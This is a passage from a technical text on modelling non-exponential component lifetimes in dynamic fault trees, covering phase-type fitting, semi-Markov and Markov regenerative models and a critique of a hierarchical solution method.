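For small t, these equations give P₃ ≈ (2/3)λ²μt³. The probability that both events have happened is about 2λ²μt³, so they happen in the dangerous order in about a third of cases. This matches the share k_B/(k_A + k_B) for Weibull shapes k_A = 2 and k_B = 1, so one extra phase is enough to correct the share of one half that constant rates gave.

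DFTCalc, a tool by Arnold and colleagues, automates this substitution. It represents each basic event as a small chain whose last jump sends a failure signal, and the gates respond to these signals. Each chain must have a single starting phase. Fitting programs often return a distribution that can start in any of several phases, so the analyst first converts it to Coxian form, which always starts in its first phase and can represent any acyclic phase-type distribution exactly.

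When DFTCalc combines the chains of two components, each state of the combined chain records the phase of both. Only one component jumps at a time, while the other stays in its current phase. If a pump fails while a valve is in its third phase, the valve remains in its third phase. The combined chain therefore keeps track of each surviving component's approximate age through every change in the system.

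### Gates as operations on lifetimes

With independent inputs, several gates correspond to simple operations on failure times. An AND gate fails at the maximum of its inputs' failure times, an OR gate at the minimum, and a cold spare gate with one spare at the sum of the primary's and the spare's lifetimes. If the inputs have phase-type lifetimes, the gate's failure time is also phase-type, and Okamura and Dohi give its matrices explicitly. Let components A and B have m and n phases.

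The chain for the sum follows A's chain until A would fail, then jumps to the start of B's chain. Its rate matrix has T_A and T_B as diagonal blocks, and the block τ_A α_B above the diagonal contains the rates of the jumps from A's phases to B's. The chain has m + n phases.

For the minimum, both chains run side by side until either component fails. Each new phase pairs one phase from A with one from B, which gives mn phases. The rate matrix is T_A ⊗ I + I ⊗ T_B, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The first term represents transitions in A while B stays in its current phase, and the second represents transitions in B while A stays in its own.

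For the maximum, the process continues until both components have failed. The chain needs the same mn pairs, plus the m phases of A for when B has failed and the n phases of B for when A has failed, for a total of mn + m + n.

Pulungan (2009), in *Reduction of Acyclic Phase-Type Representations*, applied these operations to a computer with three processors, two memories and a bus. The system fails when all the processors, both memories or the bus have failed. In APHzip's *Case Studies*, documentation for a web tool based on the method, the tree becomes a single expression:

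min(min(max(max(P1,P2),P3),max(M1,M2)),B)

Pulungan kept the mean lives at 5 years for a processor, 3 for a memory and 7 for the bus, and varied the number of Erlang phases from 1 to 100. As the phases increased, the system's failure time became less spread out and more likely to fall between three and four years. With these mean lives, the probability that the system fails within one year is 21% if the components are exponential and 0.16% if each has five phases.

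Nested operations of this kind require each component to appear only once. A gate that fails when two of three processors have failed is logically an OR of three AND gates, one for each pair, so every processor appears twice. Pulungan points out that the corresponding expression is wrong because it treats each processor's two appearances as two independent processors with the same distribution.

The time to the top event still has a phase-type distribution in such a tree. Crouzen and Pulungan state this as a theorem in *Acyclic Phase-Type Distributions in Fault Trees* for every coherent tree, by which they mean one whose events are irrevocable. It holds because we can build one joint chain in which every component appears once, and merge all the states in which the system has failed into a single absorbing state. The time to reach that state has a phase-type distribution by definition.

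The same argument covers spare gates and functional dependencies, which also produce a finite chain. It needs a qualification for priority-AND gates, which never fail if their inputs fail in the harmless order. If the chain keeps a permanent "safe" phase for those cases, they still count as survivals in the formula F(t) = 1 − α exp(Tt) **1**, but T no longer describes a lifetime that is certain to end. Strictly, a phase-type distribution describes only the cases in which the gate fails.

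Because of this closure, an analyst can solve a subsystem once and insert the result in a larger tree as a single basic event, provided the subsystem shares no components with the rest. Closure also gives a physical reason to expect phase-type lifetimes. A component modeled as a basic event, such as a power supply, often contains redundant parts of its own. If those parts fail at constant rates, the component's lifetime is exactly phase-type, even if nobody knows how the parts are connected.

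### Spares that keep their phase

A warm spare needs two copies of its chain, one for standby and one for service. In DFTCalc, the standby rates are the in-service rates multiplied by the dormancy factor d. When the gate activates the spare, the spare moves to the same phase in the in-service copy, so one that has reached its third phase in standby starts service in its third phase. Arnold and colleagues describe this assumption as remembered ageing.

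Under the rule, a waiting spare ages at d times the rate of a working unit, where d is the dormancy factor. Since exp(dT · v) equals exp(T · dv), a spare that has waited for a time v has the same probability of being in each phase as a unit that has worked for a time dv. With a dormancy factor of 0.2, a spare that has waited five years is as worn as a unit that has worked for one year.

The running example shows how much this memory is worth. If the primary fails at time v, a spare that ages at the slower rate on standby has an effective age of dv + t − v by the end of the mission. The exact probability of system failure for Weibull units, to compare with any phase-type approximation, is

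P = ∫ f(v) F(dv + t − v) dv

≈ t⁴ (1 − (4/3)(1 − d) + ½(1 − d)²)

with the integral taken from 0 to t. This gives t⁴ for a hot spare and t⁴/6 for a cold one, as before. For d = 0.5 it gives (11/24)t⁴, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at t = 0.1. A model that allowed the spare to fail on standby but treated it as new on activation would give (7/24)t⁴, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a third too low.

An analyst who uses a single dormancy factor assumes that storage causes the same kind of wear as use, only more slowly. This is doubtful for a pump whose bearings wear in service but whose seals dry out in storage. The two-copy construction could represent the difference, because the standby rates need not be a fixed multiple of the operating rates, but the analyst would need data on failures in storage to set them.

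Phases can also represent wear that an inspector can see. FFORT, a public collection of fault trees, uses a file format in which an Erlang basic event can have a threshold phase. At each inspection, a module checks whether any of its components has failed or reached its threshold. If one has, all the module's components go in for repair. A component with a repair time may deteriorate further while it waits. A constant-rate model cannot represent this preventive maintenance, because in such a model a component that has not failed is always as good as new.

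### Matching the mean and the variance

The analyst must still choose the parameters of the phase-type distribution. Okamura and Dohi distinguish fitting it to a known distribution, such as a Weibull, from fitting it to recorded lifetimes. In both cases the analyst must first choose the number of phases, and they regard the right way to do this as an unsolved problem.

The quickest method matches two moments. Yuge and Yanagi (2013), in *Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis for Systems with Nonexponential Failure Components*, use a version due to Tijms, which takes a mean and a standard deviation and returns a mixture of two Erlang distributions. They first worked out the probability that Erlang components fail in a given sequence, and then used the mixture to extend the result to other lifetimes. For a squared coefficient of variation c² below 1 and a mean M, the procedure is:

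1. Find the whole number k for which c² lies between 1/k and 1/(k − 1).
2. Set p = (kc² − √(k(1 + c²) − k²c²)) / (1 + c²).
3. Set the rate of every phase to μ = (k − p)/M.
4. With probability p, let the component pass through k − 1 phases, and otherwise through k.

The formula for p comes from matching the mixture's mean, (k − p)/μ, and mean square, k(k + 1 − 2p)/μ², to those of the target distribution. If c² is above 1, no mixture of this kind fits, and the usual substitute is a two-phase hyperexponential distribution.

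For the running example's Weibull, with shape 2 and scale 1, the mean is 0.886 and c² is 0.273. This lies between 1/4 and 1/3, so k is 4. The procedure gives p = 0.19 and a phase rate of 4.30. Because p is small, a plain Erlang with four phases is a reasonable simplification. Its c² is 0.25, and a rate of 4/0.886 = 4.51 gives it the correct mean. The number of phases completed by time t then follows a Poisson distribution, so

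F(t) = 1 − exp(−4.51t) (1 + 4.51t + (4.51t)²/2 + (4.51t)³/6)

| Time t | Weibull F(t) | Four-phase Erlang F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00995 | 0.00121 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.192 |
| 1.0 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| 1.5 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.979 |

The Erlang and Weibull curves are never more than about 0.04 apart. The Erlang also reproduces much of the effect of age. A unit that has survived to 0.5 has a 12% chance of failing within the next 0.1 under the Erlang, compared with 10% under the Weibull.

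For the mission of 0.1, however, the Erlang's failure probability is about eight times too low, which is an error on the unsafe side. A new unit must complete four phases before it fails, so its failure probability is initially proportional to t⁴, while the Weibull's is proportional to t². A two-phase Erlang with rate √2 matches both the Weibull's initial power and its coefficient. It gives 0.0091 at t = 0.1, although its mean life of 1.41 is far above the true one. For a short mission, an analyst should therefore fit the early part of the distribution rather than the mean and variance, which depend mostly on failures long after the mission.

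### Fitting by likelihood and by divergence

With recorded lifetimes, the standard approach is maximum likelihood, which looks for the α and T that make the data most probable. The difficulty is that the records contain failure times but not phases. If an observer could see every component's path, the estimates would be simple ratios: the rate of jumps from phase i to phase j would be the number of such jumps divided by the total time spent in phase i. The expectation-maximization algorithm, or EM, replaces the missing counts with averages. In the form that Okamura and Dohi describe, it works as follows:

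1. Choose starting values for α and T.
2. For each recorded lifetime, use the current values to calculate the expected time in each phase, the expected number of jumps between each pair of phases, and the probabilities of starting in and failing from each phase.
3. Add these up over all components and recompute α and T as if the totals were observed counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

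To illustrate one round of the algorithm, take a hyperexponential with two phases, equally likely at the start, with rates 2 and 0.5, and two recorded failures at times 0.1 and 3. The early failure came from the fast phase with probability 0.77 and the late one with probability 0.04. The new probability of starting in the fast phase is the average of these, 0.41. The fast phase's new rate is the expected number of failures from it, 0.82, divided by the expected time spent in it, 0.21, or about 4.0. The slow phase's rate falls to about 0.41, as the algorithm begins to separate an unreliable group from a reliable one.

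Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so the starting values matter. A rate that starts at zero stays at zero, so the analyst can impose a series arrangement by starting with one. Fitting mixtures of Erlangs is much faster than fitting general acyclic distributions, but the mixtures are less flexible.

EM suits maintenance records because it can handle incomplete data. In an example from Okamura and Dohi, the data are counts of failures in ten-unit intervals up to time 100, with two counts missing and five components still working at the end. The algorithm treats the missing counts as further unobserved quantities and averages over them too. Moment matching has no comparable way to handle missing data, which can make even the mean uncertain, and higher moments are sensitive to sampling error.

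If the target is a known density f, the corresponding aim is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the phase-type density g:

D = ∫ f(x) ln(f(x)/g(x)) dx

The divergence is zero if the two densities agree and positive otherwise. Only the term containing ln g depends on the phases, so minimizing D means maximizing the average of ln g(x) over the target distribution. Okamura and Dohi replace that average with a weighted sum over selected points. This turns the problem into maximum likelihood with weighted observations, which the same EM program can solve.

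For an Erlang with a fixed number of phases, this criterion gives the same rate as matching the mean, but it can give a different number of phases. On the running example, the divergence is 0.284 for one phase, 0.065 for two, 0.017 for three and 0.034 for four. Three phases give a lower divergence than the four suggested by the variance because the four-phase density is far too low early in life, and the divergence heavily penalizes a fit that makes real failures nearly impossible.

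Perreault, Thornton and colleagues minimized a modified divergence by direct search in *Extending Continuous Time Bayesian Networks for Parametric Distributions*. They used the absolute value of the logarithm, so that densities that were too low at some points could not offset densities that were too high at others, and summed over a grid of points up to time 2.5. Of three search methods, particle swarm optimization, which moves several trial solutions towards the best ones found so far, did best across 225 Weibull and 225 lognormal targets.

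Perreault and colleagues fit a two-phase distribution to a Weibull with scale 1 and shape 1.5. The component starts in the first phase with probability 0.98. It then either moves to the second phase at rate 1.98 or fails at rate 0.11. In the second phase, it fails at rate 1.99. The fit's mean is 0.95, about 5% above the Weibull's 0.90. Two of the rates are just below the limit of 2 that the team imposed in its experiments, so the limit may have made the fit worse. Because short, regular lifetimes need fast phases, the limit may also help explain why the method did worst on Weibulls with a small scale and a large shape. The team attributes that result to the sharp peaks of these distributions.

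### Software that accepts phases

Fault-tree software varies in its support for phase-type distributions. DFTCalc accepts acyclic phase-type distributions as basic events, with dormancy factors. The FFORT format allows only Erlang distributions, which the user specifies with a rate and a number of phases. The web service of Pulungan and Hermanns accepts Coxian and Erlang lifetimes and combines them by sum, minimum and maximum, shrinking the Markov chain after each step. Those operations cover AND gates, OR gates and cold spares, but not priority-AND gates or warm spares.

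Storm, one of the main current solvers, parses Erlang, Weibull and lognormal basic events, but its Markov-chain analysis supports only exponential ones, according to Storm's *DFT Input formats*. If a component is always in service, the analyst can work around this limit by building an Erlang lifetime from exponential events in the tree. For example, a spare gate with an exponential primary and three exponential cold spares, all with the same rate, fails after exactly four phases, so it can stand in for a basic event with a four-phase Erlang lifetime.

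Modelers can also write the chain directly for a general-purpose model checker. In *Bridging Weibull Failure Models and CTMC Verification*, Wong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated this for satellites, whose subsystems often have Weibull lifetimes in orbital data. Their workflow fits phase-type distributions and encodes them for the widely used PRISM model checker. They report accurate reliability estimates for representative subsystems, with much less growth in the number of states than with direct encoding.

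Analysts usually fit phase-type distributions in software separate from the fault-tree tool. Okamura and Dohi list several free programs, including PhFit, which can fit a known density, and mapfit, an R package that runs EM on grouped and incomplete data. The analyst then has to transfer the resulting α and T to the fault-tree tool, converting them to Coxian form if the tool requires a single starting phase.

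## The case for semi-Markov models and the problem of components that age together

Phase-type models record a component's age by adding states to the Markov chain. A semi-Markov process keeps the original states and lets the time spent in each one (the sojourn time) have any distribution. The chance of leaving at any moment depends only on the current state and the time since the process entered it. A Weibull lifetime therefore needs no more states than an exponential one. However, this single elapsed time cannot record the ages of several components, and because it resets at every change of state, the model loses the age of each component that is still working.

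### The kernel and the Markov renewal equation

*An Introduction to Solving for Quantities of Interest in Finite-State Semi-Markov Processes* (Warr and Collins, 2012) uses the example of a car that is working, under repair or beyond repair. A semi-Markov process is specified by the probability p_ij that a process entering state i goes next to state j, and the distribution F_ij(t) of the time it spends in i before moving to j. A garage may need a day to fix a car but a week to give up on it, so the waiting time can depend on the next state. The longer the car has been in the garage, the more likely it is to be beyond repair. A constant-rate chain cannot represent this, because its waiting times are independent of the next state.

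The product of the two is the kernel:

Q_ij(t) = p_ij F_ij(t)

Q_ij(t) is the probability that a process that has just entered state i jumps next to state j, and does so within time t. Summing Q_ij(t) over all j gives G_i(t), the distribution of the sojourn time in state i.

The analyst wants P_ij(t), the probability that a process starting in state i is in state j at time t. There are two ways for this to happen. Either i and j are the same state and the process has not left it, or the process made its first jump at some time x to a state k and got from k to j in the remaining t − x. This gives the Markov renewal equation, with the integral taken from 0 to t:

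P_ij(t) = δ_ij (1 − G_i(t)) + Σ_k ∫ P_kj(t − x) dQ_ik(x)

Here δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The factor P_kj(t − x) represents the restart because it does not depend on what happened before the system entered state k at time x.

The integral is a convolution, and the Laplace–Stieltjes transform turns convolutions into products. The transform of the kernel is

q_ij(s) = ∫ exp(−st) dQ_ij(t)

with the integral taken from 0 to infinity. Let q(s) be the matrix of these transforms and g(s) the diagonal matrix with the transforms of the G_i. The renewal equation becomes p(s) = I − g(s) + q(s)p(s), so that

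p(s) = (I − q(s))⁻¹ (I − g(s))

The analyst inverts the transform p(s) to obtain the probabilities P_ij(t).

The circuit breaker and the short circuit with constant rates λ and μ provide a check. The only route to the top event, state 3, runs from state 0 through state 1, in which the breaker has failed. The transforms for the two jumps are λ/(s + λ + μ) and μ/(s + μ), and their product is the transform of the top event's probability:

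λμ / ((s + λ + μ)(s + μ))

Inverting it gives the same probability as the Kolmogorov equations.

Weibull and lognormal lifetimes have no convenient transforms, so the calculation has to be numerical. Warr and Collins compute the transforms by numerical integration and invert them by summing a short weighted series of transform values. They argue that the warnings in some textbooks about unstable numerical inversion concern functions in general, and that the distributions of non-negative quantities are much better behaved. Their method needs smooth distributions, so a repair that takes exactly two hours requires a different method. An analyst can also divide time into steps and work with sums instead of integrals. *Algebraic and FFT-Based Methods for Discrete-Time Matrix Convolutions* (2026) solves the renewal equation in this form, using the fast Fourier transform to speed up the convolutions.

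Semi-Markov models suit systems in which each change of state starts a new wait. In *Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Veeramany and Pandey extended a Markov model of a nuclear plant's feedwater valve controller into a semi-Markov model, so that the time to the controller's next output no longer had to be exponential. A cold spare also fits, because it is new when it enters service.

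### A five-state model for every gate

Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi (2020), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Dynamic Fault Trees Solution through Semi-Markov Process*, applied the theory to whole dynamic fault trees. For a priority-AND gate they use the five states of the breaker example. Let A be the input that must fail first and B the other. In the numbering used for the breaker, their kernel is

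Q₀₁(t) = ∫ (1 − F_B(u)) dF_A(u)

Q₀₂(t) = ∫ (1 − F_A(u)) dF_B(u)

Q₁₃(t) = F_B(t)

Q₂₄(t) = F_A(t)

with both integrals taken from 0 to t. The first two entries describe a race in which A or B fails first. The other two give the wait for the remaining input. Following the route through state 1 to the top event gives

P(t) = ∫ f_A(u) (1 − F_B(u)) F_B(t − u) du

They then generalize the diagram so that one model covers most gates. Its states are "both inputs working", "only the first working", "only the second working", "gate failed" and "gate still operational although both inputs have failed". Four parameters select the gate:

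- The priority factor determines whether failures in the wrong order still count. For a priority-AND gate it is 0, which sends those cases to the "still operational" state.
- The sequence factor determines whether the second input can fail before the first.
- The dormancy factor describes how a spare fails on standby. Here 0 means a hot spare, the reverse of the usual convention.
- The switching probability is the chance that a spare takes over successfully.

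A functional dependency needs no gate of its own, because the trigger's failure distribution enters the transitions of the inputs that depend on it.

The hierarchical method solves a tree from the bottom up. It calculates the failure-time distribution of each gate in the lowest layer, treats those distributions as the lifetimes of single components in the layer above, and continues to the top event. Static gates need only the ordinary rules of probability. Since no model has more than five states, the amount of computation grows with the number of gates rather than the number of combinations of failed components. One of the test trees, with ten basic events, needs 160 states when modelled as a single Markov chain.

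The table gives failure probabilities from their tests with constant rates.

| Tree | Mission, hours | Hierarchical method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten events under a priority-AND gate | 1,000 | 0.3630 | 0.363 (published value) |
| Nine events, one of them repeated | 100 | 0.451 | 0.493 (Galileo), 0.600 (simulation) |
| Cardiac assist system | 100,000 | 0.3635 | 0.3650 (Bayesian network) |
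| Aircraft fuel distribution system | 500 | 0.590 | 0.556 (Petri net), 0.529 (Bayesian network) |

Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi conclude from the second tree that their method is more accurate than simulation, because it comes closer to the result of Galileo, an established fault-tree tool. That conclusion holds only if Galileo's result is correct. The simulation and an analytical formula by Yuge and Yanagi agree to within 0.0002 at every time in the comparison, and both are far from Galileo's result. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to share an error, so either Galileo's result is wrong or the tools interpreted the tree differently.

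The cardiac assist system's two pumps share a spare, which the five-state model cannot represent. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi therefore first rewrote that part of the tree with a load-sharing gate, in which each of the four transitions has its own distribution. The largest model then had five states, compared with eight in Galileo and 36 in Coral, an earlier tool that also builds its chain piece by piece.

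They call the method approximate overall but consider it exact for three types of gate, whatever their inputs: OR, sequence-enforcing, and priority-OR, which fails if a particular input fails before the others. They also consider it exact for AND and priority-AND gates if the second input is a single basic event, even if the first is a whole subtree. In all other cases the result is approximate, and repeated events make it less accurate.

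The condition on the second input makes sense if that input is exponential, because it is then memoryless and restarting its clock when the first input fails changes nothing. A Weibull basic event is just as "simple", but restarting its clock changes the answer. For an AND gate, the five-state model is not exact even with an exponential second input, because that input may fail first, and the subtree's clock then restarts. The AND result is exact only if the analyst instead multiplies the two failure probabilities, as the method recommends for static gates.

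### What the restart loses

The entry Q₁₃(t) = F_B(t) is the lifetime distribution of a new component. In a priority-AND gate, however, B has been running since the mission began. If A fails at time u, the probability that B fails within a further time x is

(F_B(u + x) − F_B(u)) / (1 − F_B(u))

For an exponential lifetime this equals F_B(x) for every u, which is why the kernel passes all the checks with constant rates. For other lifetimes it depends on u. The kernel can't depend on u, because what the process does after entering a state must not depend on when it entered, so no choice of Q₁₃ is correct in all cases.

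The hot pair of the running example, with Weibull shape 2, shows the size of the error. To leading order, the first failure occurs at time u with density 4u, since either unit may be the one to fail. If the survivor restarts as new, it fails within the remaining time with probability (t − u)². The probability of system failure is then

∫ 4u (t − u)² du = t⁴/3

with the integral taken from 0 to t. The exact answer is t⁴, so the semi-Markov model gives a third of the true failure probability. For the priority-AND gate it gives t⁴/6 instead of t⁴/2. This is the cold-spare result, because the kernel has in effect turned the second unit into a cold spare.

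For other Weibull shapes whose hazard rises with age, the restart understates the risk of a hot pair. When failure probabilities are small, it does so by the same factor by which a constant rate overstates the risk of a cold spare, for example 10 for shape 3. With three hot units of shape 2 and a restart after each failure, the calculated risk is 15 times too low. If the hazard falls with age, the restart overstates the risk because it returns the surviving unit to the start of its life, when its hazard is highest.

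An analyst who follows the hierarchical method exactly would avoid the error for a plain AND gate, which needs only the product F(t)². The error remains for a hot spare gate or a priority-AND gate, because the method uses the five-state model for both. For a warm spare, the model discards any ageing that happened on standby.

The problem can also appear when every basic event is exponential, because the output of a gate usually isn't. Aslansefat's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, gives an example. For a priority-AND gate with a single component as its first input and a cold-spare pair as its second, the hierarchical method gave a higher reliability than the full Markov chain. Aslansefat attributes the difference to a transition missing from the hierarchical model. In the full chain, the pair's primary may fail before the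 single component, leaving only the spare. The hierarchical model has no such state and treats the pair as intact when the single component fails.

When all three failure rates equal a small λ, the restart halves the calculated probability that the single component fails and then the pair fails. To leading order, the exact probability is λ³t³/3, and the probability with the restart is λ³t³/6. When the pair is the first input and the single component is the second, the two methods agree because the input that restarts is exponential.

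### The Weibull test and the published reply

In their one test with ageing components, Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi give three components of the ten-event tree Weibull lifetimes with shape 0.1 and scale 20 hours. They report that over 300 hours their method gives exactly the same curve as Merle's algebraic method, which integrates over the failure times directly. This appears to contradict the objection.

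The published result of 0.3630 for the version with constant rates is correct if the first input of the priority-AND gate is an AND over components A to E and the second is an OR over H to L. The Weibull components J, K and L are then all in the second input, the one that restarts. At 300 hours, the exact integral for this tree is about 0.008, while the kernel as printed gives about 0.017. The vertical axis of the published plot ends at 0.009, so the plotted curve fits the exact integral and cannot have come from the printed kernel. The calculation behind the curve must have kept the second input's age, but the paper does not explain how.

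The test is therefore good evidence that the software gave a correct answer for this tree, but it is no evidence that the five-state kernel handles ageing. The case is also unusual, because a shape of 0.1 makes the hazard fall so steeply that about 95% of the OR gate's failures occur in the first 20 hours. No test uses a rising hazard, for which the restart would make the calculated risk too low.

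The closest thing to a reply is in the paper's conclusion, where Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi acknowledge that semi-Markov processes have limitations when several events with general distributions run concurrently. They suggest using Markov regenerative processes or phase-type approximations instead, and cite *Investigating dynamic reliability and availability through state-space models* (Distefano, Longo and Trivedi, 2012), which uses phase-type expansion and renewal theory for systems with general lifetimes. The thesis repeats the remark three years later. So the method's inventors accept the general point, but their list of exact cases does not reflect it.

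If a tree's inputs are independent, a simpler repair than either suggestion is to replace the five-state model with the exact failure probability of a priority-AND gate, the integral of F_A(u)f_B(u), which Elderhalli and colleagues proved for general lifetimes. The rest of the hierarchical method stays the same and still needs little computation. The results are then exact as long as no event appears twice, no gates share a spare and no trigger affects several branches.

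### One global clock

A model with time-dependent rates instead uses a single clock that never restarts, so every working unit in the running example has hazard 2t at time t.

If all the rates in a chain are multiples of the same function of time, as they are here, the equations are easy to solve. Frattini and colleagues note that the solution then follows from that of a chain with constant rates. We solve the chain for a rate of 1 and replace t by the accumulated hazard H(t), which is t² for these units. For the hot pair this gives

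(1 − exp(−t²))² ≈ t⁴

which is exact. For the cold spare it gives

1 − (1 + t²) exp(−t²) ≈ t⁴/2

which is three times the true t⁴/6. The spare enters service new, but the global clock assigns it the age of the system. At any single mission time, this is also the result of a constant rate matched to the unit's failure probability. For the cold spare, a rising rate on the wrong clock is no improvement on a constant one.

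| Arrangement | Exact | Semi-Markov, clock restarts | Time-dependent rates, global clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pair, leading order | t⁴ | t⁴/3 | t⁴ |
| Hot pair, t = 0.1 | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Priority-AND, leading order | t⁴/2 | t⁴/6 | t⁴/2 |
| Priority-AND, t = 0.1 | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cold spare, leading order | t⁴/6 | t⁴/6 | t⁴/2 |
| Cold spare, t = 0.1 | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.97 × 10⁻⁵ |

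A clock that restarts at each change of state is right if the change renews the components that can fail next, as when a new part enters service or an AI agent begins again with an empty context. A global clock is right if those components have all been running since the start. Many fault trees contain both situations. For example, suppose a pump has a cold spare and a valve has been open since time zero. When the pump fails, the spare starts as new but the valve has already aged, so neither clock is right for both components.

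When rates do not share a common function of time, Frattini and colleagues suggest dividing the mission into short intervals and holding each rate constant within an interval. The model is then an ordinary Markov chain in each interval, and the final probabilities from one interval are the starting probabilities for the next. This takes more computing time but adds no states.

Frattini and colleagues' main example is a pair of processors with Weibull lifetimes of shape 2.1 and scale 1.02 years. Repairs take three days on average, and one processor failure in ten brings down the whole system at once. If a repair leaves a processor as worn as it was when it failed, a global clock is adequate because repairs are short, and the mean time to system failure is 1.81 years. If a repair makes the processor as good as new, the two processors have different ages, and they state that neither a global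 clock nor a restarting one suffices. For that case, simulation gave 4.62 years and a phase-type model gave 4.39. The assumption about age after repair therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 2.5, while the two methods differ by about 5%.

Fault-tree tools have long offered non-exponential lifetimes. DIFtree, the approach behind Galileo, divides a tree into modules that share no inputs. It solves the static modules with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent logical formulas, and the dynamic modules with Markov chains. *Combining Various Solution Techniques for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis of Computer Systems* (Manian, Dugan and colleagues, 1998) extended this approach to Weibull and lognormal lifetimes.

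Dividing the tree into modules confines the ageing problem to the dynamic modules, where accuracy depends on how the solver treats age. If the solver puts a Weibull hazard into a Markov chain as a time-dependent rate, its answer for the cold spare in the running example will be three times too high. A tool that accepts a Weibull shape may therefore still give a wrong result. The hot pair and the cold spare together make a useful test for any tool, since neither clock alone gives both correct answers, t⁴ for the hot pair and t⁴/6 for the cold spare.

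### Adding ages to the state

The most direct solution is to record the missing ages. *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (2026) does this for a single clock, turning a semi-Markov process into a Markov process by including the time since the last transition in the state. For a system of components, the state must include the age of each working component whose lifetime is not exponential. These ages are called supplementary variables.

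For the cold spare, let r(t, x) be the probability density at time t that the spare is in service at age x. Age and time advance together, and spares of age x fail at the hazard rate h(x), so

∂r/∂t + ∂r/∂x = −h(x) r

The spare starts at age zero when the primary fails, which gives the boundary condition r(t, 0) = f(t). The solution is r(t, x) = f(t − x)(1 − F(x)). Multiplying by h(x) and integrating over all ages x gives the rate of system failure at time t, the integral of f(t − x)f(x). This is the density of the sum of two lifetimes, as expected for a cold spare.

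The method is exact in principle for any number of components, but each component adds a dimension to the equation. A computer must usually replace the continuous ages with a grid. With 100 possible ages per component, two components need 10,000 cells and five need ten billion. Phases also represent age, but they require fewer states because they divide it into a few coarse stages instead of a fine grid.

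### Markov regenerative processes

Many systems do forget their past, only less often than a semi-Markov process assumes. A Markov regenerative process restarts at certain moments, known as regeneration points, and may change state in between without restarting. The thesis by Aslansefat describes such a process with two kernels. The global kernel K_ij(t) is the probability that the next regeneration comes within time t and leaves the process in state j, given a start in state i. The local kernel E_ij(t) is the probability that the process is in state j at time t and has not yet regenerated. The state probabilities V_ij(t) satisfy

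V_ij(t) = E_ij(t) + Σ_k ∫ V_kj(t − x) dK_ik(x)

A semi-Markov process is the special case in which every change of state is a regeneration.

The difference appears in the repairable version of the running example's cold spare, where a technician restores a failed unit to new condition in exactly 0.1 time units. Whenever one unit fails and the other takes over, the unit in service is new and the repair is just beginning, so the process regenerates. When the technician finishes, the state changes from "spare under repair" to "spare ready", but the unit in service is already 0.1 time units old. A semi-Markov model with these states would reset its age to zero, which would lengthen the average time between changeovers from 0.89 to 0.98. A Markov regenerative model keeps the unit's age when the state changes.

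The hard part is calculating the two kernels, because the analyst must solve for everything that can happen between regenerations. This is manageable if only one non-exponential clock runs at a time, since the rest of the system is then an ordinary Markov chain until that clock runs out. With several such clocks running at once, the kernels may be as hard to find as the answer itself. The two processors of Frattini and colleagues are an extreme case if repairs make them as good as new. Whenever one processor returns from repair, the other has already aged by a random amount, so the system never regenerates between its start and its failure. A hot pair without repair also never regenerates before it fails.

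Aslansefat's thesis ranks Markov models by what they can represent, from constant rates through time-dependent rates, semi-Markov processes and Markov regenerative processes to phase-type models. Models higher in the ranking also need more computation. The ranking is only a rough guide, because time-dependent rates solve the hot pair exactly and a semi-Markov process, which ranks higher, does not. *Non-markovian state-space models in dependability evaluation* (Distefano and Trivedi, 2013) treats renewal, semi-Markov and Markov regenerative processes within one framework, with phase-type expansion as the alternative.

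### A separate clock for every event

A generalized semi-Markov process gives each possible event its own clock. When one event occurs, the clocks of the others keep running unless the change of state cancels them, and only newly possible events get new clocks. In a hot pair, both clocks start at time zero, and the failure of one unit does not affect the other's clock. A cold spare's clock starts when the spare enters service. This rule therefore exactly models all three arrangements in the table and trees that mix them.

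*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, Budde and D'Argenio, 2020) applies this principle to fault trees with repair. Each component has one clock for failure and one for repair. At the start of a wait, the model sets the clock to a random duration drawn from the corresponding distribution. All active clocks count down at the same speed, and a component fails or returns to service when the relevant clock reaches zero. Gates and repair units are separate small models that exchange signals with the components, so an analyst can build the model of a tree from standard parts.

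When signals occur at the same instant, the outcome could depend on which one the computer processes first. Monti and colleagues proved that this order cannot affect the probabilities in their models. A simulation therefore has a well-defined answer to estimate, whereas some earlier definitions of dynamic fault trees do not guarantee one.

Simulation is usually the only practical way to solve such a model, and it is slow for reliable systems. In the running example, the cold-spare arrangement fails in about 1.7 of every 100,000 missions. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 simulated failures, or about six million simulated missions. For a failure probability of one in a billion, it would take 100 billion missions.

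Budde and colleagues use rare-event simulation to reduce this number for repairable trees with general distributions. One such technique, importance splitting, copies a simulated mission when it comes close to system failure, for example after two of three redundant units have failed. More of the computing time then goes to missions that may end in failure. Each copy continues with its own random events and has a correspondingly smaller weight, so the estimate remains unbiased.

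## How accurate phase-type fits are and how many states they cost

Phase-type models can track every component's age, but they only approximate the lifetime distribution and they make the Markov chain larger. The approximation error and the number of added states depend mainly on how much the lifetimes vary and on which part of the lifetime the mission covers.

### The fewest phases for a given variance

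Lifetimes that vary little relative to their mean need many phases. *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (Aldous and Shepp, 1987) proves that the squared coefficient of variation of a phase-type distribution with n phases is at least 1/n, a minimum that the Erlang distribution reaches.

For phases in series, the proof is short. Let phase i have mean duration mᵢ. The mean lifetime is Σmᵢ, and the variance is Σmᵢ² because the variance of an exponential duration is its squared mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

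Σmᵢ² ≥ (Σmᵢ)²/n

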